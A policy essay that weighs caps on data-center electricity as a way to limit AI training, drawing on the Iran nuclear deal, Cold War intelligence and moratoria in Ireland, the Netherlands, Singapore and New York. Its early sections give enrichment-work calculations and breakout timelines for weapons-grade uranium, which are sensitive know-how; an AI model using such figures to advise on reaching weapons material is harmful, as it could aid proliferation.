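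Most enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, hollow tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules press toward the wall, so the machine can draw off one stream with more uranium-235 and another with less. Each machine enriches only a little gas by a small amount, so operators connect many in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts the number of stages needed for weapons-grade uranium at 30–40, even with first-generation machines.

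The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much separating a plant has done. It is not a unit of energy. To make a mass *P* of product and *W* of waste from a mass *F* of feed, a plant needs

*SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)*

where the masses are in kilograms of uranium. *V* depends on *x*, the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream:

*V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))*

Suppose a plant enriches natural uranium (0.711% U-235) to make 1 kg of uranium at 90% U-235, leaving waste at 0.3%. It needs 218 kg of feed and produces 217 kg of waste. By the first formula, the work for product, waste and feed is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU. The same formula gives the work already done at each intermediate enrichment level.

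| Enrichment | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% (reactor fuel) | 26.6 kg | 124 SWU | 64% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% (research reactors) | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapons) | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Almost two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 3.67%, because the plant has by then removed 192 of the 217 kg of waste. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than one would expect from the percentages.

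The last third of the enrichment work can also be done quickly. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, which an operator can flush out in less than an hour. The operator can then feed reactor-grade uranium back into the same machines and begin making highly enriched uranium within days. Wood and colleagues call this the rapid-breakout problem. They estimate that a centrifuge plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough material for dozens of weapons a year.

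### The terms of the 2015 agreement

The limits on Iran's capacity are in EEAS's *Annex I*, which the European Union's diplomatic service publishes. These are the main ones:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the IR-1 model, all at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67% | 15 years |
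| Fordow plant | No uranium, and at most 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges | 15 years |
| Research with uranium | Four advanced models, in small numbers | 10 years |

The first limit specifies the model as well as the number of machines, which was essential because output varies widely between models. The IR-1 is Iran's oldest centrifuge, and Iran's program began with Pakistani parts and blueprints derived from early European designs. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, early European machines delivered 1 SWU a year or less, while those developed by the enrichment company Urenco by 2004 approached 100. The examples here assume that one weapon takes 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which requires about 4,800 SWU starting from natural uranium. To make that much, 5,060 machines would take about eleven months at 1 SWU a year each, or three and a half days at 100.

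The agreement also covered spare machines and empty halls. Iran had to remove its excess centrifuges, along with their pipes, valves and speed controls, and store them at Natanz under continuous monitoring. It could take an IR-1 centrifuge out of storage only to replace one that had failed, and only after inspectors had confirmed the failure. A similar rule for a power cap would require operators to put replaced chips under seal and remove the cooling from unused halls.

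Iran could continue research but was not allowed to accumulate enriched uranium from it. Test machines had welded pipes that recombined the enriched and depleted streams. Iran could study new designs on computers, but for ten years it needed approval from a commission of the parties before testing a prototype. From the end of the eighth year, it could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced models, at first without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, objected that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial limits ended.

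Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could visit Natanz every day for 15 years, monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and count centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. A secret plant would therefore have needed its own hidden supply of uranium and centrifuge parts. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site and asked for access, Iran could dispute the request for at most 24 days: 14 for talks, 7 for the commission to decide, and 3 to carry out the decision. Five of the commission's eight members were enough to decide.

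### How the limits lengthened the breakout time

A rough calculation, assuming 1 SWU a year per centrifuge and 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, shows how the limits worked together. Before the agreement, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges enriching uranium and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a stockpile of about 10,000 kg. If it was all uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, the stockpile was enough for about ten weapons. The table shows how long it would take to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

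| | 10,000 kg stockpile | 300 kg stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centrifuges | 2.1 months | 4.7 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges | 4.1 months | 9.2 months |

With either limit alone, Iran could have produced enough material for a weapon in less than five months. With both, it would have had to do more than twice as much enrichment work with about half as many machines. The official estimate of at least a year is somewhat longer than the calculated time. Part of the difference could come from the time needed to rearrange the cascades, or from machines that deliver less than 1 SWU a year.

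The limit on the enrichment level mattered as much. If Iran had been allowed to keep its 300 kg at 20% instead of 3.67%, the same 5,060 machines would have needed only about a month to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A power cap that ignored stored chips would have a weakness similar to that of an agreement that limited centrifuges but not the stockpile.

The one-year estimate covered only Iran's declared plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that the U.S. government thought Iran more likely to use secret ones, so the estimate did not fully measure how soon Iran could have a bomb. It also left out the time needed to build the rest of the weapon, about another year, though Iran could have done much of that work while enriching the uranium. The estimate was still useful in the negotiations because both sides could calculate how a proposed limit would change it.

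### What happened after the United States left

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement. In July 2019, the IAEA began to verify that Iran was exceeding the agreement's limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring. By March 2022, an American official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

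Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, the level at which 98% of the work of reaching weapons grade is done. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from that material takes only about 113 separative work units (SWU). Even the 5,060 old centrifuges that the agreement allowed could have done this in about eight days, and Iran by then had more centrifuges, including advanced ones.

American officials expected a return to the limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time, but not back to a full year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Inspectors could have put those machines back in storage, but Iran would have kept the experience. AI developers would likewise keep any better training methods they discovered while a power cap was suspended.

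Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its three known operating enrichment plants. UN sanctions returned that September, after Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause in the agreement. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. It is unclear whether the new attack affected the nuclear facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). In a memorandum with the United States that June, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, but the two sides have since traded strikes.

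American intelligence estimated after the 2025 attack that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported in May that two months of war had not changed that estimate. The bombing may thus have achieved about the same breakout time as the agreement had. But IAEA inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's last estimate includes 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, enough for at least seven weapons at 25 kg each. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the enriched uranium was under the rubble of the bombed sites.

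The IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's bombed nuclear sites. In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, it inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to *Monitoring cannot proceed while under threat, Iran tells UN nuclear agency* (Liechtenstein, 2026), published the same month.

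The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan, or "whether it contains nuclear material", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency about the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning.

The limits on Iran's enrichment broke down after a party left the agreement, not because inspectors had missed a secret plant. The limits were also temporary, and some were due to expire from January 2026, after which the breakout time would have begun to shrink even if everyone had complied. A power cap could also fail because a party withdraws or its limits expire, even if power use is metered accurately.

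### Estimating Soviet enrichment from electricity

In 1958, the CIA was trying to find out how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching at Verkh-Neyvinsk in the Ural Mountains. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through membranes. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that lighter molecules move slightly faster on average, so more of them get through. One stage changes the ratio of the isotopes by at most 0.4%, compared with 20–50% for a centrifuge. Reaching weapons grade therefore takes well over a thousand stages, and their compressors use an enormous amount of electricity.

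Electricity use was a good measure of a uranium enrichment plant's output. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt writes that the amount of material a plant produces is directly proportional to the power it consumes. He worked in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division with Charles Reeves, a former engineer at Boston Edison. One group of analysts estimated total electricity use in a plant's region and subtracted ordinary consumption, while Reeves tried to trace the power lines to the plant.

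Reeves found a photograph in a Soviet magazine of the control room for the Urals power grid. A wall display showed the region's power stations and lines, but censors had taped over the names and meters. He recognized one hydroelectric station because he had seen the same pattern of line connections in a trade journal. From there he identified the rest, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons.

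In April 1959, Reeves estimated the power supply to the Soviet enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. That was about half the consumption of the American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. A U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet plant three months later, and analysis of the images showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. Epoch AI's power estimates for data centers have a wider margin of error.

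Reeves already knew where the plant was and which technology it used. Such plants were also large enough to find. By 1965, American intelligence had located every Soviet center that produced fissile material, according to *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007).

#### How centrifuges weakened the indicator

Centrifuge plants use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion plants. Wood and colleagues put a typical centrifuge plant at 160 watts per square meter, similar to a food service business, and a gaseous diffusion plant at 10,000. A centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building, and infrared cameras cannot pick it out by its heat. Its gas leaks are too small to detect from more than a few kilometers away.

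Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every country could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. A passage from his paper, reprinted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, compares centrifuges with diffusion. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator.

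The comparison with Detroit needs some caution. The American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* cites a history saying that Oak Ridge's transmission system could supply up to 310 MW in mid-1945, including 200 MW for a different enrichment plant. It also finds that another popular claim, that Oak Ridge used about 14% of the country's electricity, is far too high. The fall in power use is clear even without these wartime figures.

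A diffusion plant used about 60 times as much power per square meter as a centrifuge plant. Floor area is only a rough guide to output, but if the power needed per separative work unit (SWU) fell by the same factor, compute per megawatt would take about twelve years to match that improvement at 40% growth a year. If algorithms also became six times as efficient each year, the power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall 60-fold in about two years.

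But AI differs from enrichment in a way that makes a power cap easier to enforce. A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of uranium, so more efficient enrichment allows a smaller plant. AI companies have instead used efficiency gains to train larger models and serve more users, and their largest sites have kept growing. Frontier companies' sites will therefore probably remain visible to satellites. A cap would be harder to enforce against a developer who only wants to match what the frontier could do two or three years earlier, because that takes much less power.

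### Uranium and computing compared

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed comparison between verifying nuclear and AI agreements. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable problems in verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that countries managed in nuclear arms control. This conclusion applies to inspecting AI chips with built-in monitoring, not to power caps, but much of the comparison is relevant to both.

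#### Limiting capacity

Centrifuge limits and power caps both restrict how fast a party can work, but not how much it can do over time. The Iran agreement addressed this by also limiting Iran's uranium stockpile and requiring it to sell or dilute any excess. A power cap can't be combined with a similarly reliable limit on trained models, because a model is a file that its owner can copy any number of times, and nobody can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy.

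#### More efficient machines

The output of a Urenco centrifuge rose from about 1 SWU a year in 1971, when the company was founded, to nearly 100 in 2004, an average improvement of about 15% a year. AI chips' energy efficiency is improving more than twice as fast.

The Iran agreement limited efficiency gains by restricting Iran to one old centrifuge model for ten years. A power cap could similarly freeze the chip models that companies may install, which would keep compute per megawatt from rising. But Iran needed only modest amounts of enriched uranium for civilian use, while millions of businesses benefit from better chips. A freeze would also be hard to negotiate between countries that start with unequal chips.

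#### Civilian and military use

Centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, just as AI chips can run a permitted service or train a prohibited model. But inspectors can measure the enrichment level of uranium as it flows through a pipe, so they could physically test whether Iran was keeping to its 3.67% limit. Inspectors enforcing a power cap would have no equally reliable way to tell training from inference.

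#### Declared and secret sites

Nearly all countries have agreed to declare their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA. Baker considers data-center locations no more sensitive than some locations governments have already disclosed, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Secret sites were the main weakness of early nuclear inspections. IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared facilities, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in buildings next to some they were visiting. After this program was discovered in 1991, the agency began to look for undeclared sites, and dozens of countries agreed to give it more access. Baker found no known major failure under the strengthened system as of 2023. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an undetected program wouldn't appear in the record.

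Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect in dust samples and which are hard to clean up completely. Inspectors searching for secret data centers would have no similar evidence, because computation leaves no residue. If a data-center operator had 24 days to dispute an inspection, as Iran did, it could remove the chips, and inspectors would find no trace of what they had computed. They would probably still find the substation and the cooling system, so a breach of a power cap would be easier to prove afterward than a prohibited training run.

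#### Nothing to weigh

The IAEA's inspections at declared sites depend on material accounting. Inspectors measure the uranium that enters a plant and compare it with the product and the waste. In the earlier example, 218 kg of natural uranium has to come out as 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium and 217 kg of waste, and any shortfall needs an explanation.

Critics of AI agreements object that computation leaves no material to weigh. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance.

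The objection is weaker against a power cap than against a limit on training or on a model's abilities, because electricity is physical and inspectors can meter it. But electricity is only an input, so inspectors can't tell from meter readings what the site produced. Under the Iran agreement, inspectors didn't have to rely on the electricity meter at Natanz, because they could check the centrifuges, the uranium and the enrichment level.

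Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium for accounting purposes. Baker suggests tracking them much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material, and estimates that the inspections would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The supply chain for advanced chips is also far more concentrated than that for uranium and enrichment equipment. Kemp doubts that technology controls can stop the spread of centrifuges, because almost any country could make them, and recommends trying to influence governments' motives instead. His argument applies less to AI while only a few factories can make the best chips.

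#### The number of owners

The agreement with Iran concerned one government and allowed uranium enrichment at a single site, while a power cap would cover hundreds of sites owned by many companies. The IAEA already inspects private nuclear companies in many countries, so this is more a practical problem than a new one. But Iran's government ran its own enrichment program, whereas a government that joined a power cap would also have to control companies that can move their work abroad.

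#### Commercial stakes

Most countries lose little by giving up enrichment, because they can buy reactor fuel on the world market. Fuel is also a small part of the price of nuclear power. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if a country's own enrichment cost three times the market price, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. Restricting data centers would affect a much larger business than enrichment. Companies would have more reason to resist a cap, and governments would have more reason to suspect that their rivals wanted it for commercial advantage.

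Countries without nuclear weapons worried that nuclear inspections would expose trade secrets and put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers responded by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, which Baker reports was critical in easing the concern about disadvantage. Under a power cap, the equivalent step would be for the countries with the most data centers, above all the United States, to let foreign inspectors meter their sites first.

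## Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore: what earlier limits on data-center power did

Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore restricted data-center power to protect their grids, land and climate targets, not to slow AI. Each used a moratorium (a temporary halt to new data centers or grid connections) or something close to one.

A moratorium is a natural experiment, because a government changes the rules in one place on a known date and researchers can compare that place with its own past or with other places. But the places were not chosen at random, as they would be in a real experiment. These governments acted where data centers were growing fast and the grid or land was running short, so growth might have slowed there anyway. The pandemic, which moved work online in 2020, and the AI boom, which began in late 2022, also affected growth.

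Five outcomes matter for a power cap: how many megawatts operators added, how much electricity they used, whether projects moved elsewhere, whether operators built their own power plants, and whether they became more efficient. Electricity use is the best documented, because Ireland's Central Statistics Office and Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 5 percent of the Netherlands' electricity* (2026) give yearly figures.

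| Year | Ireland (GWh) | Share of Irish electricity | Netherlands (GWh) | Share of Dutch electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,182 | 8% | 2,367 | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9% | 2,747 | 2.4% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 11% | 3,183 | 2.8% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% | 3,730 | 3.3% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% | 4,306 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% | 4,489 | 4.2% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% | 5,093 | 4.6% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% | 5,664 | 5.0% |

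Irish data centers drew an average of 875 MW in 2025, and Dutch ones drew an average of 647 MW. Neither country publishes a matching series for capacity.

### Ireland: a restriction on new connections

In November 2021, Ireland's Commission for Regulation of Utilities told the grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the site was in a constrained area, whether it would bring its own generation, and whether it could cut its demand on request. The regulator considered a moratorium inappropriate, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the result as a de facto moratorium. The effect was greatest around Dublin, where EirGrid, which operates the high-voltage grid, expected to make no new offers until 2028.

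Irish data centers' electricity consumption still rose 91% between 2021 and 2025, equivalent to another 417 MW running day and night. All other customers used only 3% more. Data centers accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in Ireland's metered electricity consumption in that period.

The restriction applied to new offers, so companies that already had a contract could keep building and installing servers. Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* quotes an explanation that the increase came from existing data centers using more electricity and new ones joining the grid. Most of the new sites would have had connection agreements before the restriction, since a large data center takes more than a year to plan and build.

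Growth in consumption later slowed, from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in each of the next two years. The slowdown is consistent with operators using up their old contracts, but percentage growth also tends to fall as an industry gets larger.

How much the restriction reduced consumption depends on how fast consumption would have grown without it. Between 2017 and 2021, consumption grew by 2,250 GWh, or 23% a year. If it had kept growing by 23% a year, it would have reached 9,135 GWh in 2025. The actual figure is 16% lower, which would suggest that the restriction worked. If consumption had instead grown by another 2,250 GWh from 2021 to 2025, it would have reached only 6,262 GWh. The actual figure is 22% higher, which would suggest that the restriction did nothing.

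#### Gas connections and the new policy

Some Irish developers asked for gas connections so they could generate electricity on site. The government responded in 2022 that data centers running off the grid, mainly on fossil fuels, would not fit national policy. Ruane's *CRU proposed decision paper on large energy users* reports that the regulator's 2025 draft policy acknowledged the close interaction between gas and electricity. The consumption figures cover only metered electricity, so they don't show how much on-site generation developers added.

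The CSO also has to identify the data centers itself, because the source data has no category for them. It searches for the names of known operators, reads industry reports and looks into what the heaviest electricity users do. A regulator enforcing a power cap would need a proper register of data centers.

In December 2025, the regulator replaced the 2021 restriction with a policy for all new applications, as Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the conditions for connections above 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data center, one MVA is close to one megawatt. The data center's operator must provide new generation that can run on demand, on site or nearby, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data center's yearly consumption. The grid operators also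 consider the data center's location.

The renewable condition is demanding. A 100 MW data center with an average load of 75% uses 657 GWh a year, so it would need 526 GWh of new renewable electricity annually. In *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a Dutch minister told parliament that an 11 MW offshore wind turbine produces about 41 GWh a year. At that rate, the data center would need 13 turbines.

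Ireland has therefore moved from limiting data centers' power to requiring companies to supply their own. That helps a country short of generating capacity, and The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the companies' power plants must also serve homes and businesses. But the requirement would work against a power cap, because a company that can pay for enough generation beside its servers can keep growing.

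### The Netherlands: a pause, a quota and a national limit

The two municipalities with most of the data centers around Amsterdam stopped new ones in July 2019, Haarlemmermeer on July 11 and Amsterdam a day later. Each decision lasted one year and put the existing situation "on hold" while officials wrote a policy, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019). The Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019) notes that projects already under way could continue.

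Both municipalities then set a quota in MVA. Gemeente Haarlemmermeer (2020) expected demand for 2,500 MVA of new data centers in the Amsterdam region by 2030, and warned that companies would move abroad if the region didn't accommodate at least part of it. Amsterdam chose the lowest growth option it had considered, 670 MVA by 2030. Sources differ on Haarlemmermeer's quota. The Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* gave it as 750 MVA when the municipality presented its plans, while the law firm Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* gives 550 MVA. Together, the two municipalities' quotas covered about 57% of the expected demand using the first figure, or 49% using the second.

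The pause probably had little lasting effect. By January 2025, Haarlemmermeer had granted permits for 277.5 MVA at five sites and was considering applications for another 396.3 MVA, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Beschikbare ontwikkelruimte voor datacenters* (2025). The total of 674 MVA would exceed the 550 MVA quota, though the municipality may not approve all the pending applications. The companies applied for all five permits after the pause ended, and each permit took between 8 and 25 months, so the effect of a one-year pause is hard to distinguish from delays of that length.

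Amsterdam's quota lasted about half as long as planned. The grid ran out of capacity, and in November 2023 the city council halted new projects again. In June 2025 it replaced the 670 MVA quota with a policy of "no, unless" (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam*, 2025). The ban applies to data centers with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and a connection above 5 MVA. Gemeente Amsterdam (2026) explains in its revised policy that slower growth could mean the city needs three fewer substations, which would leave more room for housing.

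The main exception in the city's designated data-center areas covers applications or preliminary talks that began before December 28, 2023. NL Times (2025) reported that four applications still fell under the old rules.

#### The national limit

In February 2022, the Dutch government halted new data centers above 70 MW and 10 hectares everywhere except the municipalities of Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, according to the Staatscourant. It renewed the halt twice, then made the limit permanent in January 2024 and reduced the exemption to smaller areas within those two municipalities.

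The exempt areas already had very large data centers, and the government considered power and land less scarce there. Existing sites and sites with permits were also exempt. In its explanatory note in the Staatsblad, the government adds that landowners who lose a right to build can claim compensation, which the state would have to pay. Exempting sites that already have permits avoids many of these claims, so a government imposing a power cap would be tempted to exempt them too.

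Construction has continued inside and outside the exempt areas. Microsoft's older site at Middenmeer, in Hollands Kroon, used 1.17 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026). That is an average of 134 MW. The company has two new halls across the highway and plans to have six. Google opened a data center in Winschoten, outside both exempt areas. That site may have received its permits before the halt, or it may fall below one of the thresholds.

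#### The Plimsollweg towers

One project in Amsterdam got past the local pauses and the national limit. The developer plans three towers of 33 MW each at Plimsollweg, in the port. It applied for a building permit in December 2019, during Amsterdam's first pause, and received it in November 2020, after the pause had ended. Amsterdam's second halt came three years later. The national limit doesn't apply because the 99 MW project has less than 10 hectares of built area.

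Members of parliament asked in January 2026 whether the project would take grid capacity from homes, schools and hospitals. The minister accepted that it would affect other developments, but said the data center had contracted its capacity before the grid operator declared the grid full, so the capacity couldn't go to anyone else. The date of that contract isn't public, and no government body had to approve it. At full load, the towers would use about 0.87 terawatt-hours a year, or 15% of what all Dutch data centers used in 2025.

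#### The same sites using more

Dutch data centers' electricity use rose by 1,363 GWh between 2018 and 2021 and by the same amount between 2021 and 2024. Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity* reports that growth slowed from 58% to 37%, but this is because the second increase started from a higher base.

The growth came from large sites, although their number stayed about the same over the last few years. *Data centres now use 5% of Dutch electricity, CBS says* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that around 50 large sites used 93% of all the electricity that Dutch data centers consumed in 2025, four times as much as large sites had used in 2017. According to Amsterdam's policy, operators need part of their unused contracted capacity for future growth, so existing sites can still expand a lot under a rule against new ones.

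Growth might have been faster without the limits, but by less than the quotas suggest. More than 14,000 Dutch businesses are waiting for a new or larger grid connection. In another reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the government named grid congestion and nitrogen pollution as limits on data centers, alongside its own stricter rules. It also noted that most of the recently announced projects had begun years earlier.

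Limits on large sites, such as Amsterdam's, could also waste electricity if they push computing back into small server rooms. When the Dutch government replaced 64 small computing centers with four large ones, its electricity consumption for computing fell from 235 to 128 GWh a year.

### Singapore: fixed megawatts by competition

Singapore stopped releasing state land for data centers in 2019 and lifted the pause in January 2022. Data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and Singapore has little land and few sources of renewable power. As in the other two countries, earlier projects continued. Construction of a 150 MW data center that Facebook had announced in 2018 went on during the pause.

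In July 2022, two Singapore government agencies, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, opened a competition for about 60 MW instead of going back to approving projects as they came. Each company could ask for 10 to 30 MW and had to design for a PUE of 1.3 or lower. The agencies also judged what each project would do for the economy. They received more than 20 proposals, and in 2023 they provisionally awarded about 80 MW in total to four winners: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The total is less than the IT power of a single building at Stargate Abilene.

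In 2024 Singapore's government announced at least 300 MW of data-center capacity for the following years, on top of the roughly 1.4 GW already in the country. A second competition, to allocate at least 200 MW, opened in December 2025.

Singapore's policy is the closest of the three to a power cap, because the government decides how many megawatts to release and then holds a competition to decide who gets them. This avoids the rush that a first-come queue encourages. The competition also gave companies a reason to improve their cooling, and a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.4 leaves power for about 8% more servers. That benefits Singapore, but it would slightly weaken a cap meant to restrain AI, and a competition that also rewarded efficient chips would weaken the cap much more.

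#### Johor and Batam

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021. By 2024, the research company DC Byte counted more than 1.3 GW, most of it still under construction or planned. Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore, also attracted data centers, on a smaller scale.

Some of this is clearly displacement. GDS promoted Singapore, Johor and Batam as one market, and it built in Johor and planned a site in Batam while seeking capacity in Singapore. A company can serve Singapore's users from a few dozen kilometers away with little disadvantage.

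But the pause can't explain most of Johor's growth. Singapore would have had to almost double its total capacity to house 1.3 GW of new projects, which would have been difficult under any policy because of its limited land and power supply. Land and electricity are cheaper in Johor, so some companies would have gone there anyway. Most of the growth also came after Singapore lifted its pause, when demand for AI was rising everywhere. Singapore's policy may still have contributed to that later growth, since the government continued to ration power for data centers after 2022. Overall, the limit probably sent the first projects to Johor, but the AI boom had a larger effect on the size of the market.

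### What the three cases have in common

| | Ireland | Netherlands | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | New grid connections, from 2021 | New sites near Amsterdam, 2019–2020, and very large sites, from 2022 | New sites, 2019–2022, then a fixed number of megawatts |
| Main exemptions | Existing contracts | Earlier permits and contracts, two areas, sites of 10 hectares or less | Projects approved before the pause |
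| Growth afterward | 417 MW in average load, 2021–2025 | 333 MW in average load, 2019–2025 | About 80 MW awarded in 2023 |
| Relocation | Not measured | Predicted, but not measured | Partly explains growth in Johor and Batam |
| On-site generation | Requests for gas connections, now a condition for large sites | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Efficiency | No clear effect | No clear effect | A condition for new capacity |

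The growth figures are not directly comparable, because Singapore's counts new capacity and the other two measure changes in actual use. They also don't measure the effect of the restrictions, since nobody knows how much capacity companies would have added without them.

The evidence is strongest on the effect of exemptions. In Ireland and the Netherlands, data-center electricity consumption rose every year, and companies with earlier contracts or permits could keep expanding. A power cap that exempted existing contracts could take effect just as slowly, and more efficient chips would make computing capacity grow faster than power use in the meantime. If AI power use in a country grew 91% in four years, as Irish data-center consumption did, and companies replaced all their chips with ones whose efficiency improved 40% a year, computing capacity would grow more than sevenfold before the cap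 had much effect.

The evidence that limits cause delay is weaker. Irish data-center growth slowed about two years after the restriction, and Amsterdam refused new projects that would otherwise have competed for grid capacity. But a full grid delays projects even without a moratorium.

The limits in all three countries could plausibly have pushed data-center projects abroad, but this shift is visible only around Singapore. Ireland and the Netherlands may have lost projects to other European countries. Data centers were growing in most of Europe anyway, so researchers would have to trace individual companies' decisions to show that this happened.

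### If the limit covered every country

A company that could not build in Singapore could build in Johor, Malaysia, and still serve the same customers. If one limit on total power covered both places, the move would use up part of Malaysia's allowance, so it would change which country has the computing capacity but not how much there is.

An agreement that left out even one suitable country would be much weaker. Johor's data-center pipeline grew from about 10 MW to over 1.3 GW in three years, though Singapore's restriction was only part of the reason. A country outside the agreement wouldn't need to be nearby to attract AI training, because training runs don't have to be close to users.

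A worldwide limit would also be harder to enforce in one respect, because companies would have nowhere else to go. Those that Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore turned away could build in other countries, so they had less reason to fight the rules or evade them. Under a worldwide limit, companies would put more money into ways around it, such as unused contracts, sites below the threshold, undeclared generators and more efficient chips. These three cases probably overstate how much computing would move abroad under a worldwide limit and understate how hard companies would try to get around it at home.

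## The American pauses of 2026: New York, Texas and the counties

New York stopped processing some environmental permits for data centers in July 2026, and Texas stopped approving new grid connections for them in August. Like the European and Singaporean governments, both governors were mainly concerned with electricity costs and the grid.

### New York's executive order

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) sets aside applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment, to build or expand large data centers, but construction itself isn't banned. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the order covers facilities that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW, so a half-empty building with a 60 MW supply would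 count. Buildings on adjoining sites count as one data center, so a developer can't avoid the pause by dividing a campus into 49 MW pieces.

A single 49 MW site is still allowed, and Davis Polk suggests that clients consider whether they can shrink their projects to fit. With a PUE of 1.4 and chips like those at Colossus 2, such a site could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 40 days.

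The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A power cap would need a much narrower exemption for research, because OpenAI and Anthropic use about half or more of their computing for research and development.

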